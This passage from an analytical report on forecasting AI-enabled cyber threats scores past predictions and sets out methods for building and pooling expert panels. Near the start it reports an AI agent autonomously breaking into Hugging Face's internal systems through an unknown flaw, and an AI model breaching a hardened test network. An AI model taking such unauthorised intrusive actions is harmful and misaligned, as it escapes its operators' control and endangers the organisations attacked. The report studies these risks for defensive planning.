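The case for counting the break-in is stronger, because the judgement concerned the development of such attacks, and an accidental attack still shows that the capability exists. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, concludes that no human directed the attack. It also reports that the model exploited a previously unknown flaw, a technique usually associated with advanced attackers. It calls the break-in the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, while Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) more cautiously calls it one of the first cases of an AI agent driving an attack. Even if the break-in was not malicious, it shows that skilled people did not have to stay involved.

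If it counts, a forecast of 25–35% gets a Brier score between 0.42 and 0.56. If it doesn't, and no other event qualifies before the deadline, the score will be between 0.06 and 0.12. Even the higher, worse score would not show that the NCSC's analysts reasoned badly, because events that a good forecaster calls "unlikely" on the British scale should still happen about three times in ten, and the same assessment warned that technical surprise was likely.

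By December 2026 the NCSC was telling organisations to redo older risk assessments. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that an AI model had broken into a well-protected British test network on every run, and that the NCSC considered cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC's own assessment of May 2025 falls within that period.

Researchers don't deserve too much credit for predicting the break-in either. Many had warned that AI systems might escape human control, but a general warning without a date or a probability can't be given a Brier score.

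### Twice as many vulnerabilities

FIRST forecast about 59,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, with a 90% interval from roughly 30,000 to 118,000. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. At the same average pace, the year would end at about 114,000, just inside the interval, but a faster pace in the last weeks could push the total above it.

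A year earlier, FIRST had forecast about 45,500 vulnerabilities for 2025, and the total was roughly 48,000. Extrapolating from past counts worked well until AI changed how quickly people could find flaws. FIRST was right to make its 2026 interval very wide, but its central estimate still followed the old trend.

More recorded flaws don't automatically mean more danger, because software makers find and fix many of them before attackers find them. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers exploit about 670 of 48,000 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,000, so the number exploited roughly doubles when the number recorded does.

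That seems to conflict with the NCSC's November briefing, when, according to Martin, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries. Both could be true if attackers are using a wider range of flaws without breaking into many more organisations. The figures may also change, because investigators sometimes discover months later that attackers were using a flaw.

For a hospital's security team, the number of exploited flaws and the time it has to install each patch matter more than the total or the 1.4%. A researcher could cite the total as proof of what AI can do, while a practitioner could cite the 1.4% as proof that attackers ignore nearly all of the flaws.

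### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, nearly 1,500 experts ranked false information, which the Forum linked to AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Billions of people were due to vote in that period, and the Forum warned that false content could undermine newly elected governments.

Some deepfakes did appear. That same month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. But later counts of AI-generated election content were small. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of it across that year's British, French and European elections. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major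 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive.

Counts of viral deepfakes show that the wave of convincing fakes many people feared didn't arrive. They don't prove that AI had no effect, because they miss private messages and can't measure lost trust. The technology was good enough to make convincing fakes, but Kapoor and Narayanan argued that political deception had never depended on it, since anyone could already mislead voters easily with an old photograph and a false caption.

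### Scoring forecasts fairly

Vague wording is the main obstacle to checking past forecasts. Mandel and Barnes found that about 20% of the numerical forecasts in the Canadian reports had outcomes too ambiguous to score, because the analysts hadn't defined the event precisely. Roughly another 16% of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. The warning of a "sharper escalation" in 2026 neither defines the event precisely nor gives a number. When a forecast is ambiguous, someone who doesn't know the outcome should decide what would count as the forecast coming true.

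A scorer can also give ambiguous outcomes a value between 0 and 1. Mandel and Barnes did this to test whether leaving out the ambiguous cases had distorted their results. They entered a partial occurrence as 0.75, an unknown one as 0.5 and a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, and the average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. This works as a check on a large collection of forecasts, but it is a poor way to settle a single dispute, because entering the Hugging Face break-in as 0.5 would favour whoever had forecast something close to 50%.

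People sometimes prevent the harm they were warned about. After the warnings about the 2024 elections, 20 technology companies promised to fight deceptive AI content, and the US telecoms regulator ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal. These steps may have prevented some deepfakes. But forecasters can excuse any false alarm by saying that their warning worked, so those who say this should name the measure, show that it came in time and explain how it stopped the harm. Comparing places that took precautions with places that didn't is better still. The best solution is to state in the forecast what it assumes about precautions, as the NCSC did in 2025 when it limited one judgement to the case where defences lagged or stayed the same.

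A single event rarely separates a good forecaster from a lucky one. Suppose a practitioner had given the RAND question 4% and a researcher had given it 30%. The researcher's Brier score would be 0.09, more than 50 times the practitioner's. But both thought the attack probably wouldn't happen. The practitioner gave the actual outcome, no attack, a probability of 96% and the researcher gave it 70%, so it favours the practitioner by only about 1.4 to 1. It would take 47 independent questions of this kind, all without an attack, to favour a forecaster who says 4% over one who says 10% by 20 to 1.

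People also choose cases after they know the results. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that many scholars and officials think critics of US intelligence generalise unfairly from a handful of cases. Nobody could check this, because the agencies did not systematically score their own estimates. The nine forecasts in the table have a similar weakness, since they attracted enough attention for someone to compare them with events. A fair record of an agency's forecasts would cover a set chosen before looking at outcomes, such as every key judgement in one report. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment has eight key judgements, and none gives a threshold for how much more harm AI would do.

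### Errors by type of question

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated benchmark scores, biologists underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, the NCSC thought fully automated attacks unlikely, and FIRST underestimated how many flaws people would find. Forecasters have more often overestimated dramatic real-world events, as they did with the election deepfakes, the emergency NATO or UN debate and the laboratory trial with novices.

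These errors don't divide neatly by profession. The NCSC and FIRST, which speak for practitioners, both underestimated capability. Practitioners and officials have also overestimated harm. Sulmeyer writes in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists, journalists and US government sources long anticipated. AI researchers played no part in those warnings, which were made over decades. Attackers have struggled to predict what an operation would do and to assemble enough experts to run it at scale.

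Several cases break the pattern. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so forecasts of capability can be too high. The NCSC made a correct forecast about the world when it expected more attacks. It was also right, at least until 2025, that attackers would gain most in social engineering. Both forecasts were about familiar crimes becoming more common, and such forecasts seem to do better than forecasts of new kinds of catastrophe.

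Deepfake voice cloning had little visible effect on elections, yet Europol lists it among the tools that fraudsters now use routinely. The capability was the same, but a fraudster can profit from deceiving one pensioner, while a campaign that deceives a few thousand voters may change nothing. A forecast that gave a single figure for the harm from deepfakes would have been wrong about either fraud or elections.

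The Hugging Face case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that harm lags years behind capability, because it was an actual intrusion into a company and not just a test score. Still, the known damage was small, and no attacker is publicly known to have repeated the whole operation on purpose.

### Forecasts that are still open

The NCSC's November 2026 judgement can be scored by 2028. The agency thinks it "highly likely" (80–90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. Its Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.04 if they do, and between 0.64 and 0.81 if they don't. Scorers must first decide whether "AI-powered" includes malware that AI only helped to write, or whether the malware must use an AI model while it runs. The forecast is much more likely to come true under the first definition.

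Richard Horne gave no probability for his "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, but the claim can be tested against a threshold. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. To be unprecedented, a rise from that level would have to exceed the increase of 115 between the two previous years, which means a total of at least 196. A return to 204 would meet that threshold without being a record total.

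The 6–12 months Amodei gave in his warning about a botnet across the entire internet end on 12 September 2027. If no such botnet appears by then, that would not refute the warning, because it is a claim about capability. Checking it would require agreeing with him on a test, such as how many machines a swarm can take over and hold on a large simulated network with active defenders.

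## Choosing the panel

Neither profession has been more accurate on every kind of question, so an organiser who relies on only one will probably be badly informed about at least one link of the threat chain. It works better to decide what knowledge each link requires and then find people who have it, whatever their job titles.

### Filling seats by link

For a question such as whether criminals with AI agents will force ten hospitals to turn away emergency patients, the organiser writes out the chain of events and asks what someone would have to know to estimate each link well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models of cyber risk that use a similar breakdown.

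| Link | Knowledge it needs | People to invite |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals can get a capable agent | What current agents can do on realistic networks, and how far behind the freely downloadable models are | AI evaluators, developers of open models |
| They use it against hospitals | Which gangs attack hospitals, what they earn, what puts them off | Cybercrime detectives, threat analysts, criminologists, fraud investigators |
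| An attack gets through | How intruders enter and how soon staff notice | Incident responders, hospital security staff |
| Emergency patients are turned away | How long a hospital can work without its computers | Hospital emergency managers, insurers |

Two or three specialists per link are enough to show whether they agree. A few generalists, such as superforecasters, should look at the whole chain, because the links aren't independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Specialists who each consider one link may miss this.

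Panels on AI threats tend to leave out fraud investigators, insurers and criminologists. Jackson and colleagues drew on a typical mix, a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Fraud investigators follow the money after a theft, and criminals on underground forums often find moving that money harder than the hacking. Insurers see what attacks cost, because a company that wants its claim paid has a reason to report a loss that it might hide from the police. Insurers also have a reason to estimate risk accurately, since they lose money on claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. Criminologists study why people start offending and why most people with the opportunity don't, which is most of what the second link is about.

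The organiser should also check whether candidates rely on the same sources. Two threat analysts from different firms may both have formed their views from the same yearly breach report, and together they would add little more than either would alone. Asking every candidate which three or four sources most shaped their opinion can help reveal this.

### What a mixed panel adds

There is a simple mathematical reason to want people who disagree. If a panel's answer is the average of its members' estimates, then

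panel's squared error = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the panel's. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses it in what he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

Suppose an organiser asks a detective and a researcher how many hospitals suffered a ransomware attack last year, and the true number is 18. The detective says 10 and the researcher says 30, so their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. The panel's answer is the average of their guesses, 20. Each guess is 10 away from it, so the spread, or average squared distance from the panel's answer, is 100. The panel's squared error is 104 − 100 = 4, far smaller than either member's.

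The identity holds for any set of numbers. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the panel's, plus the difference between the panel's estimate and the truth. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because the members' differences from the panel's estimate add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the panel's squared error.

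But the panel did well only because the truth lay between the two estimates. If the detective had said 30 and the researcher 50, the spread would still be 100, but the members' average squared error would be 584 and the panel's would be 484. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores, so a panel that mixed them would have underestimated them too.

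Disagreement alone also does not make a panel more accurate. If a third member who knows nothing about the question guesses 90, the spread rises from 100 to about 1,156, and the panel's squared error rises from 4 to 642. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) criticises political arguments that rely too heavily on a related theorem about diverse groups, and argues that ability and diversity do not contribute equally to such results.

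For a single yes-or-no event, a panel's average estimate can never beat its best member's. The outcome counts as 0 or 1, so every estimate lies on the same side of it. If a researcher gives the hospital shutdown 22%, a practitioner gives it 1.5% and it doesn't happen, the average has a Brier score of 0.014, which is better than the researcher's 0.048 and worse than the practitioner's 0.0002. Averaging is still sensible because nobody knows in advance who the best member will be, and it may be someone else on the next question.

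### How many people

Page also gives a formula for how much a larger panel should help:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n* + covariance × (*n* − 1) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of members. Bias is how far off the members' estimates are on average, variance is how much each member's estimate tends to scatter, and covariance is how much members tend to err in the same direction together. The results below assume a bias of 5, a variance of 100 and a covariance of 40, which are invented figures.

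| Members | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125 |
| 5 | 77 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 20 | 68 |
| 100 | 65.6 |

The error stays above 65 however many people join. Going from 10 members to 20 cuts it by 3. Choosing 10 members whose errors are less alike, so that the covariance falls to 20, cuts it by 18. Ten people from different kinds of work should therefore have a smaller error than twenty who go to the same conferences.

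These figures assume new members are as good as existing ones, and a panel of experts is never a random sample. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) proved that when an organiser doesn't pick people at random, a simple average of their answers isn't always better than a typical individual's answer, although some rule for combining the answers, fixed in advance, is always better.

Eight to twelve people is a reasonable size for the hospital question, since that covers every link and further members add little. It is much too small to measure whether the professions differ, which would take a survey of a hundred or more people from each.

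### How employers and professions shift judgments

People may disagree because of what they or their employers stand to gain, as well as because of base rates, operational knowledge and expectations of AI progress. The best evidence that employers matter comes from older disputes about chemicals and nuclear waste.

In 1992 Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. In a shorter account, *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic reported an "affiliation bias" in which toxicologists who worked for industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated some of the questions with 312 British toxicologists.

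| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Britain: the same statement | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Britain: animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict humans' | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than university toxicologists did, but trusted them less when a test had found cancer. The American survey had the same pattern. Government toxicologists had no product to defend, yet their agreement fell by 15 points between the two statements, so the British figures don't neatly fit the apparent explanation that people doubt a method only when it gives an unwelcome answer.

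The gap may also have other causes. Women made up 38.1% of the British university toxicologists and 22.9% of those in industry, and women rated 27 of the 29 hazards in the survey as more dangerous than men did. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of toxicity testing. Slovic and colleagues thought more research was needed to separate these influences. A Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their gender, employer and general outlook on society.

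Barke and Jenkins-Smith separated profession from employer more clearly in *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, people who worked for universities or for state and local governments also tended to see greater risks than business consultants, federal staff and people in private laboratories.

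Money is only one explanation for such patterns. *Subconscious value influences on science* (2025) lists several others in a dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals. Scientists choose employers whose outlook they share, employers hire people who suit them, and colleagues come to think alike. The same could be true in AI. Someone may join a safety team because they fear AI, and a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal that fear.

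Organisers should therefore vary the employers within each profession. If all the researchers on a panel work for AI companies and all the practitioners work for governments, nobody can tell whether a gap between their judgments comes from their training or their employers.

### Who gains from a warning about AI

Practitioners who dismiss Amodei's warnings as marketing think that AI companies exaggerate the risks of their systems, while Jackson and colleagues believe that frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to understate them. Both could be true, since a company may gain by talking up next year's models and playing down the risks of the one it sells today. An organiser therefore has to ask which answer to each question would benefit the company, rather than discount all its estimates in the same way.

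A panel without the companies would lack evidence that nobody else has. Only Anthropic could study the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest in how well they orchestrate an attack, not in their technical skill. But its staff and automated safeguards chose the accounts, and Anthropic also wrote the activity summaries it analysed. Someone outside the company might have summarised the same accounts differently. So the link about attempts should have both a company analyst and someone with separate evidence, such as a detective.

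Security vendors have a simpler interest, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. Darktrace sells AI-based defences, and its *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents said AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation, and 92% agreed that such threats were forcing them to upgrade their defences significantly. The wording doesn't distinguish firms that suffered a break-in from firms that bought new software because they were worried, so the 73% doesn't estimate how many firms attackers have harmed. Findings that go against the publisher's interest usually deserve more trust, such as the fall in the share who felt inadequately prepared for AI-powered threats, from 60% in 2024 to 46% in 2026.

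The clearest recent failure is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security, which one of them co-founded. The paper counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to gangs it classed as AI users. The attacks by the eight gangs it names add up to exactly 2,272, so it included every attack by each of those gangs. LockBit alone accounted for 815. If the paper had not classed LockBit as an AI user, the figure would have been 52%.

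The summary went further and stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In September, before the withdrawal, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a security news site, said that AI had powered all 2,272 attacks and that the statistic wasn't theoretical.

Siegel and colleagues also listed the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, an error any experienced threat analyst would have caught. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings almost complete nonsense, and that Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, laughed at the method. Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals are using AI more, someone should find a way to measure that use, and companies can prepare now.

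The paper was wrong because of its counting method, and it would have been just as wrong if nobody involved had worked for a vendor. Scientists who defend industry research make a similar point. Their slogan, according to *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* (2012), is "judge the science, not the scientist". If industry money disqualified people, they argue, it would also disqualify many government scientists, because industry helps fund many of the studies that governments require. Scientists outside industry also depend on funders whose interests can influence them.

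That reply is strong when outsiders can check the work. Critics could show what was wrong with the MIT paper because it named the gangs and gave the totals. The reply is much weaker for a private estimate of what an unreleased model can do, or for a forecast about 2030, because outsiders can check little beyond the person's record and reasons. An organiser should worry most about conflicts of interest where the evidence is hardest to inspect. Everyone on the panel should declare their employer, funding and shareholdings, and no link should depend on people who would all gain from the same answer. Participants in the workshop added that an organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it.

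### Scarce people and secret evidence

The ideal panellist would know both AI and the kind of attack in question. Workshop participants thought that only such people could give meaningful estimates, and that they were very rare. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more specialists see how AI systems work in practice. Until then, an organiser can assign a researcher and a practitioner to the same link and have each brief the other. The researcher might demonstrate a current agent, and the practitioner might explain a real break-in step by step. Each should write down an estimate before and after the briefing. Otherwise their views may converge without a record of how they first differed, as happened at the University College London workshop on AI crime.

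Some risk modellers have tried using language models to stand in for experts, which is cheap and quick. Jackson and colleagues report that such models are biased towards well-documented situations and that different models give inconsistent answers. Having AI estimate the danger from AI is also somewhat circular. Several copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so by Page's formula they would add little more than a single copy. The models' answers could be a useful extra check, but the models shouldn't be panel members.

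Secrecy makes recruiting even harder. An intelligence analyst may not be allowed to explain a figure, an incident responder may have promised a client confidentiality, and an AI company may hold back its test results. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact numbers. On a panel, an analyst could say that the chain leaves out gangs who get in through a hospital's suppliers, without saying how she knows. The participants also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

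Other panellists shouldn't defer too much to secret evidence, though, since the US intelligence agencies' prediction market did no better than the Good Judgment Project's.

### Who sat on the National Academies' consultation

In June 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a rapid expert consultation, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). Two of its three authors work at universities, and the third, Paul England, is at Datica Research. The National Academies also list five outside contributors, including Dawn Song of Berkeley, Peter Weinberger of Google and the chief of Texas Cyber Command. The five reviewers are mostly from security companies and investors. A family fund paid for the work, not an AI or security company.

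Judging by their affiliations, these 13 people cover the links on capability and defence well, but none is at a police force, an insurer or a criminology department. That gap matters for one of the main conclusions, that AI will lower the barriers to exploiting software flaws in sophisticated ways. Nadya Bliss made the same point when she told ASU News that a sophisticated attack used to need a fairly sophisticated attacker (*AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026). Whether lower barriers will bring many more attackers is a question about the second link, and a criminologist on the panel could have said how little beginners on underground forums had gained from AI up to the end of 2025.

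The National Academies asked the authors how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and ruled out formal recommendations. The authors weren't trying to estimate the number of attacks, so for the hospital question an organiser could use their work on capability and defence but would need other people to estimate the number of attempts. The 13 listed reviewers did not see the final draft and were not asked to endorse its conclusions, so the list should not be read as a set of endorsements.

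## Collecting and weighting the panel's answers

The University College London workshop left no record of what each profession thought before the discussion. To avoid that, an organiser needs to collect participants' numerical estimates privately first, then combine them using a rule chosen in advance.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a version of the Delphi method. According to *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, the protocol began with Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. Its developers later tested the whole protocol in the IARPA forecasting tournament.

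1. Investigate: each panellist researches the question and privately sends in a first estimate. Panellists may consult anyone except one another.
2. Discuss: the organiser sends everyone a chart of the first estimates under codenames, and a facilitator asks why they differ.
3. Estimate: each panellist privately sends in a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically and reports the individual ones alongside the result.

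For a quantity, the organiser asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the panellist is that the range contains the true value. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from settling on a best guess and adding a little on each side. Suppose a detective thinks that between 2 and 20 hospitals will suffer a ransomware attack next year, with a best guess of 6, and is 60% sure of the range. To compare this with other panellists' 80% ranges, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 25. For the probability of a single event, the organiser needs only the lowest, highest and best estimates.

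The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and nobody has to agree at the end. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of starfish on a reef. All but one of the experts thought it was 0.5 or lower, but the remaining expert's estimate raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

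For a mixed panel, the organiser should also record each person's profession and employer with their first estimate, but leave them off the chart so that panellists respond to the reasons given and not to job titles. Everyone should estimate the overall probability before seeing the threat chain, and then the probability of each link. The first-round answers show how far the professions differ, and the second-round answers show how much of that gap remains after panellists exchange evidence.

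The organizers can hold back background data until after the first round, because people anchor on the numbers they see. The exercise takes two to six weeks for up to 30 questions, plus preparation.

### Two groups that read the same benchmark differently

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on AI cyber risk in a two-hour online workshop. The experts considered a criminal gang that had already got into a large company by phishing, and estimated the probability that it would then succeed in making malware. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% if the gang had no AI help. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the experts gave a new probability, assuming that the task was the hardest the gang's AI model could solve. The fastest human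 teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, but two of them had misread what was asked. Murray and colleagues removed answers from those two, leaving five people's estimates for the three hardest tasks. The experts' average estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

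Two groups of experts worked with the same material. For the hardest task, group A's final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both of group B's were 38%. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model this good would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few people know how to use AI well for it.

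This resembles the argument between researchers and practitioners, but the organisers did not divide the groups by profession. They put people from the public and private sectors in each group and separated colleagues from the same organisation. The estimates that members made privately before the discussion suggest that some of the gap arose during it. On the second-hardest task, one member of group A began at 40%, closer to group B's 32% and 35% than to the 55% and 60% from the rest of group A. After the discussion that person moved to 55%, and the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

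Five people can't establish much, but an organiser who put the detectives and the researchers in separate discussions could produce a gap like this and mistake it for a difference between professions. It is safer to mix the professions within each discussion and compare their first estimates.

The workshop had other weaknesses. Participants had seven and a half minutes for each first estimate and knew the 25% baseline from the start. They also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pulled to raise their answer each time. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement and recommended uplift studies instead.

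### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for up to 50 sets of numbers, covering ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability, and revised them after a workshop led by superforecasters. This can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues, which explains why so few people agree to do it.

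The nine experts differed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of gangs, their attempts per year and the damage from each success. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI became more capable. They differed less about probabilities partly because a probability can't go above 1. But a panel that estimates only probabilities could still miss much of the disagreement, because the number of attempts has no such limit.

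Not everyone answered carefully. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same number for every level of AI ability. An organiser should ask the experts about answers like these before pooling them.

For the other eight attacks, the modellers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. Both human experts and these simulated ones made estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its parts together, the differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

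In an earlier test, the simulated experts closely matched only one of two groups of human experts, and Murray and colleagues found that they tend to agree with the more conservative humans. Adding five of them to an equally weighted panel would therefore give one side five extra votes. The modellers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Equal weights and log-odds

The simplest way to pool probabilities is a plain average, which counts every panellist equally and so gives more weight to the profession with more members on the panel. In the invented hospital example, the figures were 21.6% from researchers and 1.5% from practitioners. With eight researchers and four practitioners, the plain average is 14.9%, but if each profession counts for half, the average is 11.6%. The organiser should choose between these methods before seeing any estimates.

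Averaging quantities is riskier. Cooke (2026) reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors on single-number forecasts seem to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are fairly common. If so, adding more people may not bring the average closer to a stable value. The 10.16 starfish are a small example.

IDEA organisers usually average everyone's lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. If one expert expects 0–10 attacks and another expects 90–100, this produces a range of 45–55, which both consider wrong. Averaging the two probability distributions is better because it leaves half the probability near each expert's range. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 studies the ranges from averaging the experts' values were too inaccurate to pass a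 standard statistical test. Hemming and colleagues know of this kind of evidence but still recommend averaging the values because it is simple.

A common alternative for probabilities is to average the log-odds. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, and a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(1/24 × 2/3) = √(1/36) = 1/6

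Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. The plain average of 4% and 40% is 22%.

Averaging log-odds gives the same result whether the panellists update on new evidence before the organiser pools their answers or the organiser updates the pooled figure afterwards. If a new report should double everyone's odds, for example, averaging log-odds gives 25% either way. Plain averaging gives 32% if the panellists update first and 36% if the organiser updates the pooled figure.

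The drawback of averaging log-odds is that very low estimates have a large effect on the result. If the panellist who said 4% had said 0.04%, the plain average would fall only from 22% to 20%, but the log-odds average would fall from 14% to 1.6%. Few people can tell 0.04% from 0.4% by intuition, so the pooled answer would depend on a difference that means little. An estimate of exactly zero, like Matt Tait's "zero chance", makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other estimates are.

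The choice between averaging the panellists' probabilities and pooling their log-odds should depend on why they differ. If one of them is probably right and nobody knows which, the plain average is the correct probability. Pooling log-odds makes more sense when the panellists broadly agree about how attacks work and each has seen part of the evidence. Most arguments about AI threats are closer to the first case, so a plain average is the better default.

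### Extremising

Extremising means moving the pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the pooled 14% becomes 6%. The Good Judgment Project's winning method in the IARPA tournament included a step like this. The reasoning is that if each forecaster knows something the others don't, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has.

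For rare events, extremising can move the answer the wrong way. Suppose a detective and a researcher both start from a base rate of 1%, and each has separate evidence that raises the estimate to 4%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 4, so together they should raise the probability to about 15%. Extremising by 1.5 would instead lower the shared 4% estimate to 0.8%, because it pushes estimates away from 50%. The combined evidence should push the estimate away from the base rate, which is close to 50% only when an event is about as likely as not. For most AI threats, an organiser should skip extremising.

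### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to people who have shown that they can express their uncertainty accurately. Before the real questions, panellists answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each one, a panellist gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas:

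weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least α, and is 0 otherwise

T = 2N × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

N is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and *p* is the share that should have. T is zero when the two shares match in every bin and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score I is higher for people who give narrower ranges. The cut-off α excludes people whose C is too low.

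Suppose three panellists answer ten seed questions.

| Panellist | True answers in each bin | Average share of the scale that the 90% range covers | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1, 4, 5, 0 | a fifth | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Emil | 2, 3, 3, 2 | a tenth | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Faye | 3, 2, 2, 3 | a twentieth | 0.002 | 2.38 | 0.004 | 0 |

For Dina, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11), or about 1.5, and a perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly 68% of the time. Faye gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so she falls below the 0.05 cut-off and gets no weight. If Dina gave the hospital shutdown a 4% chance and Emil gave it 40%, the weighted average would be 11%, half the plain average of 22%.

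### Seed questions about AI threats

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, advise that seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real ones, use a similar format and preferably be about the future. They should be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard, and at least two specialists should check them. For the hospital question, an organiser could use some of these:

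- Capability: in 50 attempts, how many times will a named, freely downloadable AI agent take over a copy of a hospital network?
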